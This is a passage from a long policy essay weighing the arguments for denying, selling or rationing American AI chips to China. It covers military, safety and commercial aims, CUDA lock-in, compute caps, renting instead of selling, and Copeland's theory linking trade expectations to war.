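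Amodei gives a narrower purpose in a footnote, where he writes that "the goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." He adds that everyone, including people in authoritarian countries, should share in AI's benefits to science and medicine. A rule written for that purpose would restrict chips by user rather than by total quantity. A hospital in Shenzhen could have all the chips it wanted if the seller could be sure they stayed there, but the army should have none, since even a modest number can run a trained model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese models, which would make such a rule hard to enforce. Anthropic's own policy is also in tension with the footnote, since it would exclude even a Chinese-owned drug maker. According to Chhabra, since September 2025 the company has refused access to its models to any company in the world that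 is majority-owned by entities headquartered in restricted regions such as China.

Other writers worry about dangerous AI in anyone's hands. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that mass exports would let more actors train hazardous models, and that buyers outside China could misuse chips too. A government that took this concern seriously would hesitate over big sales to any country outside its closest allies, not only to adversaries. It would prefer renting out computing power to selling chips, because an American data centre can check its customers and stop a suspicious training run. It would also have to worry about American companies that publish their models' weights, since AI Frontiers notes that retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards may be easier than training one from scratch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of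 Control* contends that American policy started from this general concern in 2021 and 2022 and then narrowed to China, which would make the current rules a poor fit for the original concern.

The last purpose is to gain time for safety work. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he supported export controls but still worried about a race, and that he feared the United States and China being evenly matched. Anthropic reasons that companies with a rival close behind will skip tests before releasing a model, and that governments will be reluctant to make them test. But a lead helps safety only if the leader gives up some of it. A company with a 12-month lead that delays a model by six months for testing has six months left. This purpose therefore calls for domestic rules as well as export controls. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing of the most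 powerful models and a government power to block their release. He lists chip controls among measures that "preserve optionality" and says that those measures are not enough. Delaying models for testing conflicts with the aim of maximising the lead, which gives American companies a strong reason to go as fast as they can.

Members of Congress can put off choosing among the four purposes, because keeping the best chips from China serves all of them. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren called for bills to "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips" in a joint statement reported in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act also has sponsors from both parties, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to become Speaker of the House in January, supports the package. This coalition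 would probably divide over chip sales to friendly monarchies or compulsory testing of American models, because the four purposes have very different implications for those policies.

### The cost to sellers and allies

Even if the controls work and China stays behind, American companies and allied countries still pay for them. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, by McGuire's account. It now tells investors to expect no revenue from there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Since chip companies fund research from sales, denial could weaken the lead it is supposed to protect.

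A former congressman writing in Townhall cites as a precedent a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered.

His example applies better to the pressure on allies than to China. Huawei already has strong reasons to do without American technology and, according to the figures above, is still far behind. But the MATCH Act would, if necessary, extend American controls to foreign chipmaking machines, and Dutch and Japanese companies could respond as the satellite makers did.

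Smith and Burack reply that the sellers lose little, because demand for chips exceeds supply. Jensen Huang said that "everything is sold out", although Nvidia later tried to soften the remark. While the shortage lasts, other customers will buy the chips that China cannot. Feith adds that American success means leading in cloud services, models and applications as well as chips, and that chip sales would help Chinese companies compete in all of these. AI Frontiers rejects the idea that buyers of American chips will keep using American software. Huawei's 5G equipment came tied to Huawei's software, but an Nvidia chip runs Chinese models just as well as American ones.

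These answers work for Nvidia as long as the shortage lasts, but they are much weaker for ASML, which sells chipmaking machines to China. Feith says equipment may be the most important export-control issue of all, but restricting it is also the part of the policy that costs allies most. Amodei's coalition would at least offer them shared supply chains in return.

ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, would keep the allied controls on chipmaking equipment but drop the blanket bans on chips, which it believes are speeding up China's progress. This position accepts much of the case for denial. However, a Dutch company would lose sales while an American one kept them, which may be hard to justify to the Dutch government.

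### The facts the case depends on

All four purposes depend on American chips making Chinese AI substantially better. They also depend on China's other sources of compute staying small, and the record supports this second condition less well. In January 2025 Amodei suggested that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. The estimates Feith cites for smuggling through 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s.

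The value of the controls depends as much on timing. Smith and Burack concede that nobody designed them to be fully effective forever. If the decisive years for AI come before 2030, while China's chips are still poor, even an imperfect delay could be worth a great deal. If they come in the 2040s, China will have had two decades to build its own industry, and the United States will have given up the sales for much less benefit.

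The military argument for denial also depends on whether officials can keep civilian chips away from the army. If they could, Amodei's stated goal would permit large civilian sales. Every version of the case for denial also assumes that denying chips does not raise the risk of war by more than a lead lowers it.

The safety purpose depends on how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, which export rules cannot affect. Even a two-year lead over China would leave each company with rivals close behind.

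## The case for selling to them

Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He was not asking for unlimited sales, and in April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the United States should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first ones. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, also opposed selling China the newest chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The dispute is therefore mostly about selling chips that are good but not the best, and about what America gets in return.

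Defenders of sales make four arguments: buyers come to depend on American technology, their money pays for American research, China will end up setting the world's standards if it cannot buy from America, and reaching the frontier first matters less than American officials think. People often combine these arguments, but they rest on different facts, and one can accept any of them without the others.

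The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that broadly agrees with Huang, acknowledges that his view serves Nvidia's commercial interest. But it cites a Reuters report that Micron has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act.

### Dependence on Nvidia's software

Developers usually write an AI model in a framework such as PyTorch, which works with many kinds of chip. The framework passes each step to a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, on a particular kind of processor. A fast kernel must closely fit the chip's memory and layout, so one written for an Nvidia chip will run badly on a Huawei chip, or not at all. Nvidia's collection of kernels, and the tools for writing more, is called CUDA. A company that moves to Huawei can keep much of its PyTorch code, but its engineers must replace the kernels, tune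 the new ones and look for new bugs.

Huang told Patel that developers stay with CUDA because when a program fails, the fault is probably in their own code and not in the code below it. A program written for CUDA will also run on several hundred million Nvidia processors, in every large cloud. That draws in new developers, whose software makes CUDA more useful to the next ones. He compares it to x86 and ARM, the processor designs behind most personal computers and phones, which rivals have found very hard to displace. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he does not want them to learn another system.

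American officials hoped this habit would give them power. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". He wanted to stay one step ahead of whatever China could build, so that China would keep buying. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave compared the plan to that of a drug dealer, who hooks customers first and has power over them later.

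This kind of power comes from the threat to stop selling, and a buyer who believes the threat will prepare for it. Suppose losing Nvidia would cost a Chinese company $10 billion, and keeping a second version of its software ready for Huawei's chips would cost $1 billion. The second version is worth having if the chance of a cut-off is above 10%. Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips for China three times between 2022 and 2025, so any sensible buyer would put the chance well above that. The United States could promise a reliable supply instead, but the threat would weaken as the promise became more convincing.

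The Internet Governance Project makes a similar argument against export controls. It cites Farrell and Newman, the political scientists who popularised the term "weaponized interdependence", and argues that a state which exploits others' reliance on it pushes them to rely on it less. But this argument counts just as much against Lutnick's plan, which he announced on television. Chinese leaders called the remark insulting, and Beijing pushed harder to move away from foreign chips, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report.

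A better version of the argument is that sales slow the growth of a rival system even if Washington never threatens anybody. Whatever Beijing wants, each Chinese company would rather let others find the bugs in Huawei's software, and few will take on that work while they can buy Nvidia's chips. Lutnick gave this view some support in 2026, when he told senators that Chinese cloud companies wanted the H200 but that their government had not let them buy it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. Beijing would have little need to stop companies that preferred Huawei. But the episode also shows that Beijing can overrule these companies, and they won't become dependent on chips it keeps out.

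It is also unclear whether the lock-in holds the largest customers. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips, and that big laboratories write many of their own kernels anyway. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", and said that moving a model takes a lot of work. But Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Google is selling its chips in growing numbers. CUDA probably has its firmest hold on small companies and university researchers, who, unlike Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, cannot afford a team of kernel engineers. Patel also expects AI systems to become good at writing kernels, since a computer can easily check whether a kernel is correct and fast, and that would make switching cheaper for everyone.

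The cost of switching causes another problem for the argument. If Chinese developers could not manage without Nvidia, denying them its chips would hold back Chinese AI, as supporters of denial say. If they could manage, threatening to cut them off would have little effect. Huang told Patel that people without a better choice will take the only one they have, which is true but implies that they can manage with that choice.

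This problem might be partly resolved if switching away from American chips would be very hard for China in the first year but easy by the fifth. In that case, the United States has one good chance to threaten a cutoff. A ban today would use it up, while continued sales would save it for a crisis, such as one over Taiwan. Even then, a cutoff would only stop China from getting more chips.

### Money for American research

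Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI business coalition, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that losing large markets shrinks the capital that sustains American innovation. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost American suppliers $158 billion in market value and cut their revenue by 8.9% on average. The estimate covers far more than AI chips and measures market value and revenue rather than research spending, but losing 8.9% of revenue would hurt most companies.

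In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion and spent $9.2 billion on all operating expenses, including research (Nvidia, 2026). It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses. Licensed chip sales to China made up only about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

A fairer test would use the whole market that Nvidia says it has lost, which Huang put at $50 billion in 2025. If Nvidia won all of it at its usual margin of about 75%, it would gain some $37 billion a year before other costs, which is less than half of its operating profit for one quarter. Nvidia already has enough money to pay for more engineers and good ideas, though it may have trouble finding them.

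Nvidia might not lose any revenue either, given the shortage that Smith and Burack pointed to. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong" despite the new rule on rented computing, as NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports. She also said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales next year. Both could be right if Jefferies counted the orders at risk without allowing for the waiting customers Kress expected to replace them.

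Kress had good reason to reassure investors, but the opposite statement would have helped Nvidia's lobbyists more, which makes hers more believable. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in sales this quarter, even without selling AI chips to China. The quarter has an extra week, but weekly sales would still rise by about 4%.

One reply is that China would take older chips that Americans no longer want. Kress's own figures make this doubtful, because customers renewing rentals of Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. The reply might still hold for new H200s if their production lines had spare capacity and the memory they need were not scarce.

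The better reply is that shortages end. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years. Nvidia expects strong demand through 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. After that, losing a market could reduce revenue, and a company that had been away for years might struggle to get back in. The argument also applies better to suppliers with weaker sales than Nvidia's.

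The US government has not acted as if it believed the research argument. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) observed that if money helps technology companies build faster, the government was slowing American companies by taking a share of their sales to China. The same objection applies to the later 25% tariff on the H200.

Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks, made a different argument, also reported by Axios, that Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei. This uses the relative-gains argument in favor of sales, since a billion dollars means little to Nvidia but may mean a good deal to a company that is trying to catch up. But as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's supply and leave Huawei's revenue mostly intact.

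### Who sets the world's standards

White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in 2025 that he feared Chinese chipmakers would jump ahead "because they have a monopoly in the Chinese market" (Semafor's *Debatable*, 2025). Supporters of selling argue that sales at home would pay for better and cheaper Huawei chips, and that Chinese developers would tune their models to run on them. Because the models are free to download, people in other countries would adopt them and then buy the hardware that runs them best. Eventually Chinese companies would sell chips, cloud services and models together across Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Huang told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first.

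Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that Huawei might do well abroad because it already sells huge numbers of phones and other devices outside the United States. Future AI systems will probably divide their work between the device and a distant data centre, so a country where many people use Huawei devices has a reason to build Huawei data centres too. Brookings expects this to matter only if American chips are at most slightly better than Huawei's. It recommends selling China capable chips, but not the best ones, to weaken the incentive to develop rivals.

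The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huawei's protected home market the strongest argument against the hawks, and says that the argument survived Huang's disgrace. The argument is serious, but it depends on several things going right for Huawei. Beijing can protect the market as easily as Washington can, and an American offer to sell does not open a market that the Chinese government has decided to close. Huawei also needs chips to spare, because as long as Chinese customers want more than it can make, every chip it exports is one that they go without. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues that there will be no real competition in chip sales for a long time because Chinese production is so limited, whereas Huang says that China has plenty.

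Huawei's chips must then compete abroad with Nvidia's. Patel doubted that they could, since American controls on chipmaking equipment leave Huawei with an older manufacturing process. Huang replied that manufacturing matters less than people assume. He said that transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, yet Blackwell is 50 times as good. The 50-fold figure seems to describe energy efficiency on favourable tasks, because a B200 is only 2.3 times as fast as an H200 by the official measure of speed. Even if the figure is right, most of the gain came from design and software, which are Nvidia's strengths, so it is a weak reason to fear Huawei.

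The weakest step in the argument is the link from models to chips. Anyone can adapt an open model to new hardware, and Nvidia would have every reason to adapt a popular one. Huang boasts that his engineers often double the speed of a customer's software. His argument is stronger for customers in poorer countries, who may take whatever works without modification. He also cites telecommunications as a precedent, saying bad policy drove American companies out of that industry. AI Frontiers' reply about 5G applies here too, since open models aren't tied to a particular company's chips.

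Wright reports that Chinese cloud companies have committed roughly $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027. That is a large sum, though less than Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter.

Much of the standards argument concerns the rest of the world rather than China. The United States could sell freely to India and Kenya while refusing Beijing, and this would give those countries less reason to turn to Huawei. The argument is therefore a better objection to broad restrictions on third countries than to a ban on China. Extending it to China requires showing that keeping Nvidia in the Chinese market would leave Huawei noticeably weaker elsewhere.

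Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, then chips, and applications at the top, and asks why the American chip industry should lose a market to benefit the companies that make models. But chip sales can hurt the model makers too. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) warned that H20 sales could help the world adopt Chinese models trained on American technology. In Huang's view, America would still be winning in that case because the world would still run on American chips. Patel gave him the example of a Chinese company using Nvidia hardware to find security holes in American software before anyone could fix them, and Huang conceded that this would not be good.

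### Whether being first is what matters

The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. It relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which argues that states gain wealth and power mainly by using new technologies across their economies, and that inventing them first matters less. Huang similarly calls applications the most important layer of his cake.

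A country with weaker AI can gain more from it if more of its firms use it. Suppose the leading country's AI makes the firms that use it 10% more productive, but only a fifth of its firms do. Its rival's AI raises productivity by only 6%, but three-fifths of its firms use it. If the firms are of similar size, productivity rises by 2% in the first country and 3.6% in the second. On this view, rules that keep China six or nine months behind the frontier deprive American companies of a market and have almost no effect on the real contest, which is over how widely AI is used.

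The project cites the war in Iran, where better chips, planes and intelligence did not make the government surrender. Feith drew nearly the opposite lesson from Israel's strikes there in 2025. Both can be right, since technology may help an army hit its targets without winning the war. The example weakens the claim that a small lead would decide a conflict on its own, but most supporters of denial need only believe that it would help.

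Ding's thesis also fits awkwardly with chip sales because spreading AI through an economy takes a lot of inference. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes the H20 as a cost-effective and powerful chip for inference. If national power depends on how widely a country uses AI, selling China large numbers of these chips helps it become more powerful. Someone who accepts the thesis could reasonably worry less about the largest training runs and more about China's total supply of chips, which is already McGuire's concern.

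Defenders of sales can answer that a lack of chips seldom holds back AI adoption. A factory in Chengdu that wants to use AI needs staff who understand it, decent data and managers willing to change how they work, and a small model may be enough. Where this is true, selling or withholding chips has little effect on China's economy, so the commercial benefit of a sale counts for more. It is uncertain how far this applies to China, since executives at its AI companies complain of a lack of compute.

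The thesis also concerns power that builds up over decades, but some uses of AI could do harm much sooner. Patel worries about software flaws, which one side could exploit without superintelligence if it had a few months to find them before the other side patched them. He added that a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand. A country needs a good model to have such a hacker and a great many chips to run a million of them, so an early lead and wide deployment both matter here. Huang answered that American and Chinese researchers should talk and try to agree on what not to use AI for, but such talks would be worth having with or without chip sales.

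## The case for limited supply: older chips, caps on the total, and renting

Many people in this debate would let China have some American compute, but they disagree about what to limit. A government could allow only older or slower chips, cap the total amount of compute, set the order in which companies serve customers, or restrict the form of supply, for example by letting companies rent out compute but not sell chips. Each of these limits requires officials to measure something that someone has a reason to hide.

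### Older chips

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies. The Biden administration dropped this approach when its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible". The second Trump administration has revived it and favours selling chips about 18 months behind the best, as Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan recount in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

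Supplying only older chips is attractive because Nvidia earns money from chips that its biggest customers have moved past, while American companies keep the faster ones. The limit is also easy to apply, since officials need little more than a chip's specifications and launch date. A chipmaker's best way around it would be to slow down a new design until it counted as an old one, but the January 2026 rule prevents this by allowing only chips already on sale.

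The weakness is that a buyer can make up for age with numbers. By the official measure of speed, about 227,000 H200s equal 100,000 of the newer B200s. Three things limit this substitution:

- **Power.** Nvidia rates an H200 at up to 700 watts and a B200 at about 1,000, so the older chips would draw about 159 megawatts and the newer ones 100. This matters less in China, which has abundant electricity.
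- **Networking.** Chips training one model must constantly exchange results. Using more than twice as many means more cables, more breakdowns and more time spent waiting for the slowest chip.
- **Memory.** The 227,000 H200s would have about a third more memory bandwidth in total than the B200s. The difficulty is in making them, because they need more scarce high-bandwidth memory for each unit of compute.

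Older chips are a poor substitute for newer ones in one enormous training run but a good one for serving users or running many small experiments, which need less coordination between chips. A rule that allows only older chips does not limit how many are sold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated the number of H200-class chips sold as the central question, since several million would help China far more than a few hundred thousand.

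A fixed lag also doesn't account for the chips China can make itself. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so selling China chips with a constant 18-month lag would give it hardware further and further ahead of its own.

### A cap on the total

Phillips-Robins and Tan take as given that the administration wants to sell chips to China, and propose limiting China's total compute. They define a country's total as its stock of AI processors, weighted by how effective each one is. They think the United States leads China by roughly 10 to 1, and that the ratio is probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Under their proposal, officials would approve sales as long as the lead stayed at about 8 or 9 to 1. In addition, no chip sold could be better than the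 latest one China makes in commercial quantities.

A small example shows why a limit on age is not enough. Suppose the United States starts the year with compute equal to 10 million H200s, and China with 1 million. During the year Chinese factories make the equivalent of 400,000 more, and China buys 900,000 H200s. The starting stocks are invented, but the other two figures are close to estimates in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from a Washington think tank. It expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, and the January rule to allow sales of up to 890,000. Every chip sold is a generation old, so the generation rule is met. The outcome depends on how fast American compute grows:

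| | US compute grows by half | US compute triples |
|---|---|---|
| US total at year's end (millions of H200s) | 15 | 30 |
| US lead without sales to China | 10.7 to 1 | 21.4 to 1 |
| US lead after selling 900,000 H200s | 6.5 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| H200s that a 9-to-1 cap would allow | 270,000 | 1.9 million |

With slower growth, the American lead falls from 10 to 1 to 6.5 to 1, even though China receives no new-generation chips. If American compute triples, the lead still widens, but by much less than it would without the sales. CNAS puts the historical growth rate at about threefold a year, so the second column is closer to recent experience.

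The second column also shows that a cap on the ratio can be looser than the existing rule. At 9 to 1, it would allow more than twice the sales CNAS expected under the January rule. But Phillips-Robins and Tan believe that rule could allow as many as 2 million. The two estimates probably count different chips, since CNAS's rises to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials license every type that qualifies.

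John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wanted a tighter cap. In August 2025 he urged the Commerce Department to hold China's compute to 10% of America's, warning of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". His *SCALE Act* (2026), introduced in April, would lower the limit to 5%, above which officials would deny licences by default. Rented chips and chips in Russia, Iran and other listed countries would count towards the limit. If America has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, China is already at 8% to 11%, so the bill would in effect ban sales for now. Even if American compute tripled, as in the example, the 5% limit would leave room for only 100,000 H200s.

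A cap is harder to administer than any rule about individual chips. Officials would have to estimate China's existing stock, its factories' output, its legal imports, the amount of smuggling and how long chips last. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. In the example, if the starting lead were between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, China would have between 830,000 and 1.11 million H200s' worth of compute. That range of 280,000 is larger than the quota in the first column.

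Under a cap on China's total computing power, Beijing would gain by hiding chips, since each hidden chip would let China buy another legally. Nvidia would also benefit from a low estimate of China's stock. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate that stock once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are poorly equipped to gather commercial intelligence, and that one wrong estimate would distort a year's orders for chips that last several years. They would set the target ratio according to which mistake is worse, making it stricter if underestimating China is the greater danger.

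### A threshold that moves

Any fixed limit on speed goes out of date. In an Asia Society essay, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo notes that the October 2022 rules set the threshold for "advanced" chipmaking at the 16- and 14-nanometre processes. Leading factories had already moved on to the newer 7- and 5-nanometre processes.

Triolo proposes a sliding scale of performance, which officials would review regularly with advice from a standing panel of industry experts. He suggests redefining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin chips or their planned successor, Feynman, which would presumably make Blackwell chips exportable. Officials could then stop chasing smugglers of older chips and focus on a narrow set of new ones. He argues that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, and that large numbers of weaker chips give "good enough" results for this. If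 he is right, his scale would do little to hinder that goal, and little to address worries about China's total compute.

Moolenaar's bill would tie the threshold to Chinese chips instead. Exported American chips could be at most 10% better than the best Chinese chip in mass production. A Chinese chip would count only if its maker produced enough to meet a quarter of the demand from companies in the listed countries. If no chip qualified, officials would refuse every application.

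This limit would block sales of both the H200 and even the slow H20 if officials applied it separately to TPP and memory bandwidth. The comparison by Phillips-Robins and Tan implies that Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and memory bandwidth of about 3,200 gigabytes per second. Adding 10% gives limits of about 13,200 and 3,520. The H200 exceeds both, and the H20 exceeds the bandwidth limit, with 4,000 gigabytes per second.

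The 910C might not qualify anyway. CNAS cites forecasts of 300,000 and 600,000 910Cs for 2026. Even 600,000 would meet a quarter of demand only if total demand were 2.4 million chips or fewer, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s alone. The test also conflicts with the bill's stated aim of crowding Chinese chips out of their home market, because Nvidia could return only after a Chinese chip had become established there.

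To set the threshold, officials would need to know how well Chinese chips perform and how many of them factories can make. Beijing might exaggerate a chip's performance to raise the threshold, so Moolenaar, like Phillips-Robins and Tan, would exclude prototypes. His bill's 5% cap is a further safeguard, because an exaggeration that raised the threshold would also raise the official estimate of China's total. Under Triolo's plan, the greater risk is that chip companies on the advisory panel would push for a loose definition of "cutting edge".

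### American buyers first

The Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* would have let chipmakers sell to China only what American customers did not want. Before applying for a licence, a company would have had to advertise the chips publicly and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them. It would then have had to favour any American buyer that took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. Officials would have had to refuse the licence unless the company also certified that it had no backlog of American orders, could foresee none over the following year, and was not offering foreigners better terms.

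Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* stresses that the act was a right of first refusal, not an export ban. In a shortage, the difference would have been small, because the backlog test covered "comparable" chips from similar production lines. CNAS points out that the H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Blackwell chips, so one overdue American order for Blackwells could have blocked sales of H200s to China. The act would have protected American customers, and protected the American lead only as a side effect, since it put no limit on the number of chips China could buy once the shortage ended.

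CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* objects that the act would cover even older chips, and compares it to the AI Diffusion Rule, the abandoned worldwide licensing scheme. The act would have covered older chips, but it only loosely resembled the Diffusion Rule. Its priority rule applied only to sales to listed countries and companies based there, and the act would have exempted trusted American companies from some existing licence requirements elsewhere.

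The Senate included the act in the defence bill it passed in October 2025. David Sacks had urged Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, and it did not survive negotiations with the House. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. The act's sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, responded that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill with much the same aim, as Eastland reports. Huang replied that he didn't know the bill's details.

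Officials enforcing such a law would need to understand chipmakers' order books, delivery times and factory capacity, which the companies know much better. A chipmaker could quote Americans longer delivery times so that no order was officially late. American companies could also order chips they did not need, just to keep them from Chinese rivals, and the bill required officials to write rules for requests made in bad faith. CNAS doubts that exporters can honestly make even the January rule's simpler promise not to delay American orders. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced production capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

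### Renting instead of selling

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that renting offers most of the benefits of selling and keeps the chips under American control. Nvidia sells the chips to an American cloud company, which earns more by renting them to Chinese customers. The cloud company can check who those customers are and cut them off in a crisis. Each renewal is also a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three or four years. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator, whose maker can't control what the owner powers with it, and a company that rents out compute to an electricity supplier.

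But a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers cloud services more than sufficient for frontier training and intelligence analysis, though not for some battlefield systems that need chips on site. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips completed a large training run in 47 days, so cutting off access in the third month would be too late to stop it. Renting may also give the supplier less bargaining power than RAND suggests. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, longer than RAND expects a buyer to keep its chips.

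Renting out chips differs meaningfully from selling them only if the cloud company controls what its customers do with them. Moolenaar's 2025 letter suggested that cloud companies keep records of each computing job and refuse military users and anyone attempting a frontier training run. Chinese companies could then use American chips to run a shopping assistant but not to train a rival to the best American models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this kind of control as managing the accumulation and use of compute over time, which takes more continuous work than stopping shipments.

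Officials or cloud companies would have to know who each customer really was and what its computing jobs were for. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability, and they would lose revenue if they checked customers too closely. A customer could also hide behind a shell company, disguise its location, or split a training run among several data centres so that its full size was not visible at any one of them.

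An American data centre would give officials the most control. US law also allows intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, so renting to Chinese developers could let Washington see what they are doing. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. The November 2026 rule has made large rentals there harder, but those customers may not move to American data centres.

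Renting avoids one problem with selling, which is that Beijing can keep approved chips out of China. It was still doing so in June, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), while Tan found Alibaba and ByteDance using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. But cutting off rentals would give Beijing more reason to build its own supply, and Tan says Washington could use that power only once.

| Design | What it limits | What officials must measure | Who might cheat, and how |
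|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips | Age of each chip | Specifications and launch date | Chipmakers, by slowing down new designs |
| Cap on the total | China's compute relative to America's | Chinese stocks, output, imports and smuggling | Beijing, by hiding chips |
| Moving threshold | Speed of each chip | The industry frontier, or Chinese chips' performance and output | Chip companies, by lobbying for a loose definition; Beijing, by exaggerating |
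| American buyers first | China's place in the queue | Orders, delivery times and factory capacity | Chipmakers, by quoting long delivery times; American buyers, by placing false orders |
| Renting | Ownership and, with monitoring, use | Customers' identities and computing jobs | Customers, by using shell companies or splitting jobs; cloud companies, by not checking |

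## The case that denial raises the risk of conflict and of an unsafe race

Supporters of denial want a large American lead because they think advanced AI may decide which country is stronger. Some critics accept this and draw the opposite conclusion, because Chinese leaders may believe it too. Their argument has four steps:

1. The United States cuts China off from a technology that Americans themselves call decisive.
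2. China's leaders conclude that the United States intends to keep their country weak.
3. They therefore expect less from peace and from future trade.
4. They withhold goods that the United States needs, race to catch up with less care for safety, or attack before they fall further behind.

The second step can follow even if the United States has no hostile intent. The same chip ban would serve both the limited lead that Anthropic favors and the largest possible lead that McGuire favors. Because Beijing cannot tell which of these Washington wants, a cautious Chinese government will plan for the larger one.

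If AI is an ordinary commercial technology, China has little reason to fight over it and the United States has little reason to withhold it. If AI is decisive, a lead is worth much more, but falling behind is also much more frightening. The claim that AI is decisive therefore strengthens both the case for denial and this objection to it.

### Copeland's theory of trade and war

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals say it does, because both sides would lose their gains from trade if they fought. Realists reply that depending on a rival makes a state vulnerable and may tempt it to seize what it needs. Jack Snyder, in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), sees considerable evidence for both views.

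Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), tries to explain when each view is right. He argues that leaders who expect good trade in future have a reason to keep the peace, while leaders who depend on trade and expect to lose it may come to see war as the lesser evil. A simplified version of his theory is:

Value of peace = p × gains from trade − (1 − p) × cost of a cutoff

Here p is the chance that trade continues. When an import is cut off, a country that has built its economy around it loses the gains from trade and also bears the cost of rebuilding its economy.

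Suppose a country's leaders value continued trade at 100, a cutoff at −60, and a war at −10. If they think trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace is worth 84 to them. If they think the chance is 30%, peace is worth −12, and war looks slightly better. They would prefer war at any chance below about 31%. The amount of trade is the same in both cases, and only the leaders' expectations differ.

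On this theory, selling chips does little for peace if the buyer expects the sales to stop. Perry World House argues that China already knows the United States could restrict its access at any time, and that a temporary pause in the controls does not change this. If so, approving some H200s would hardly raise p. But new restrictions could still lower it, especially if they covered goods that China now expects to keep buying, such as Dutch lithography machines.

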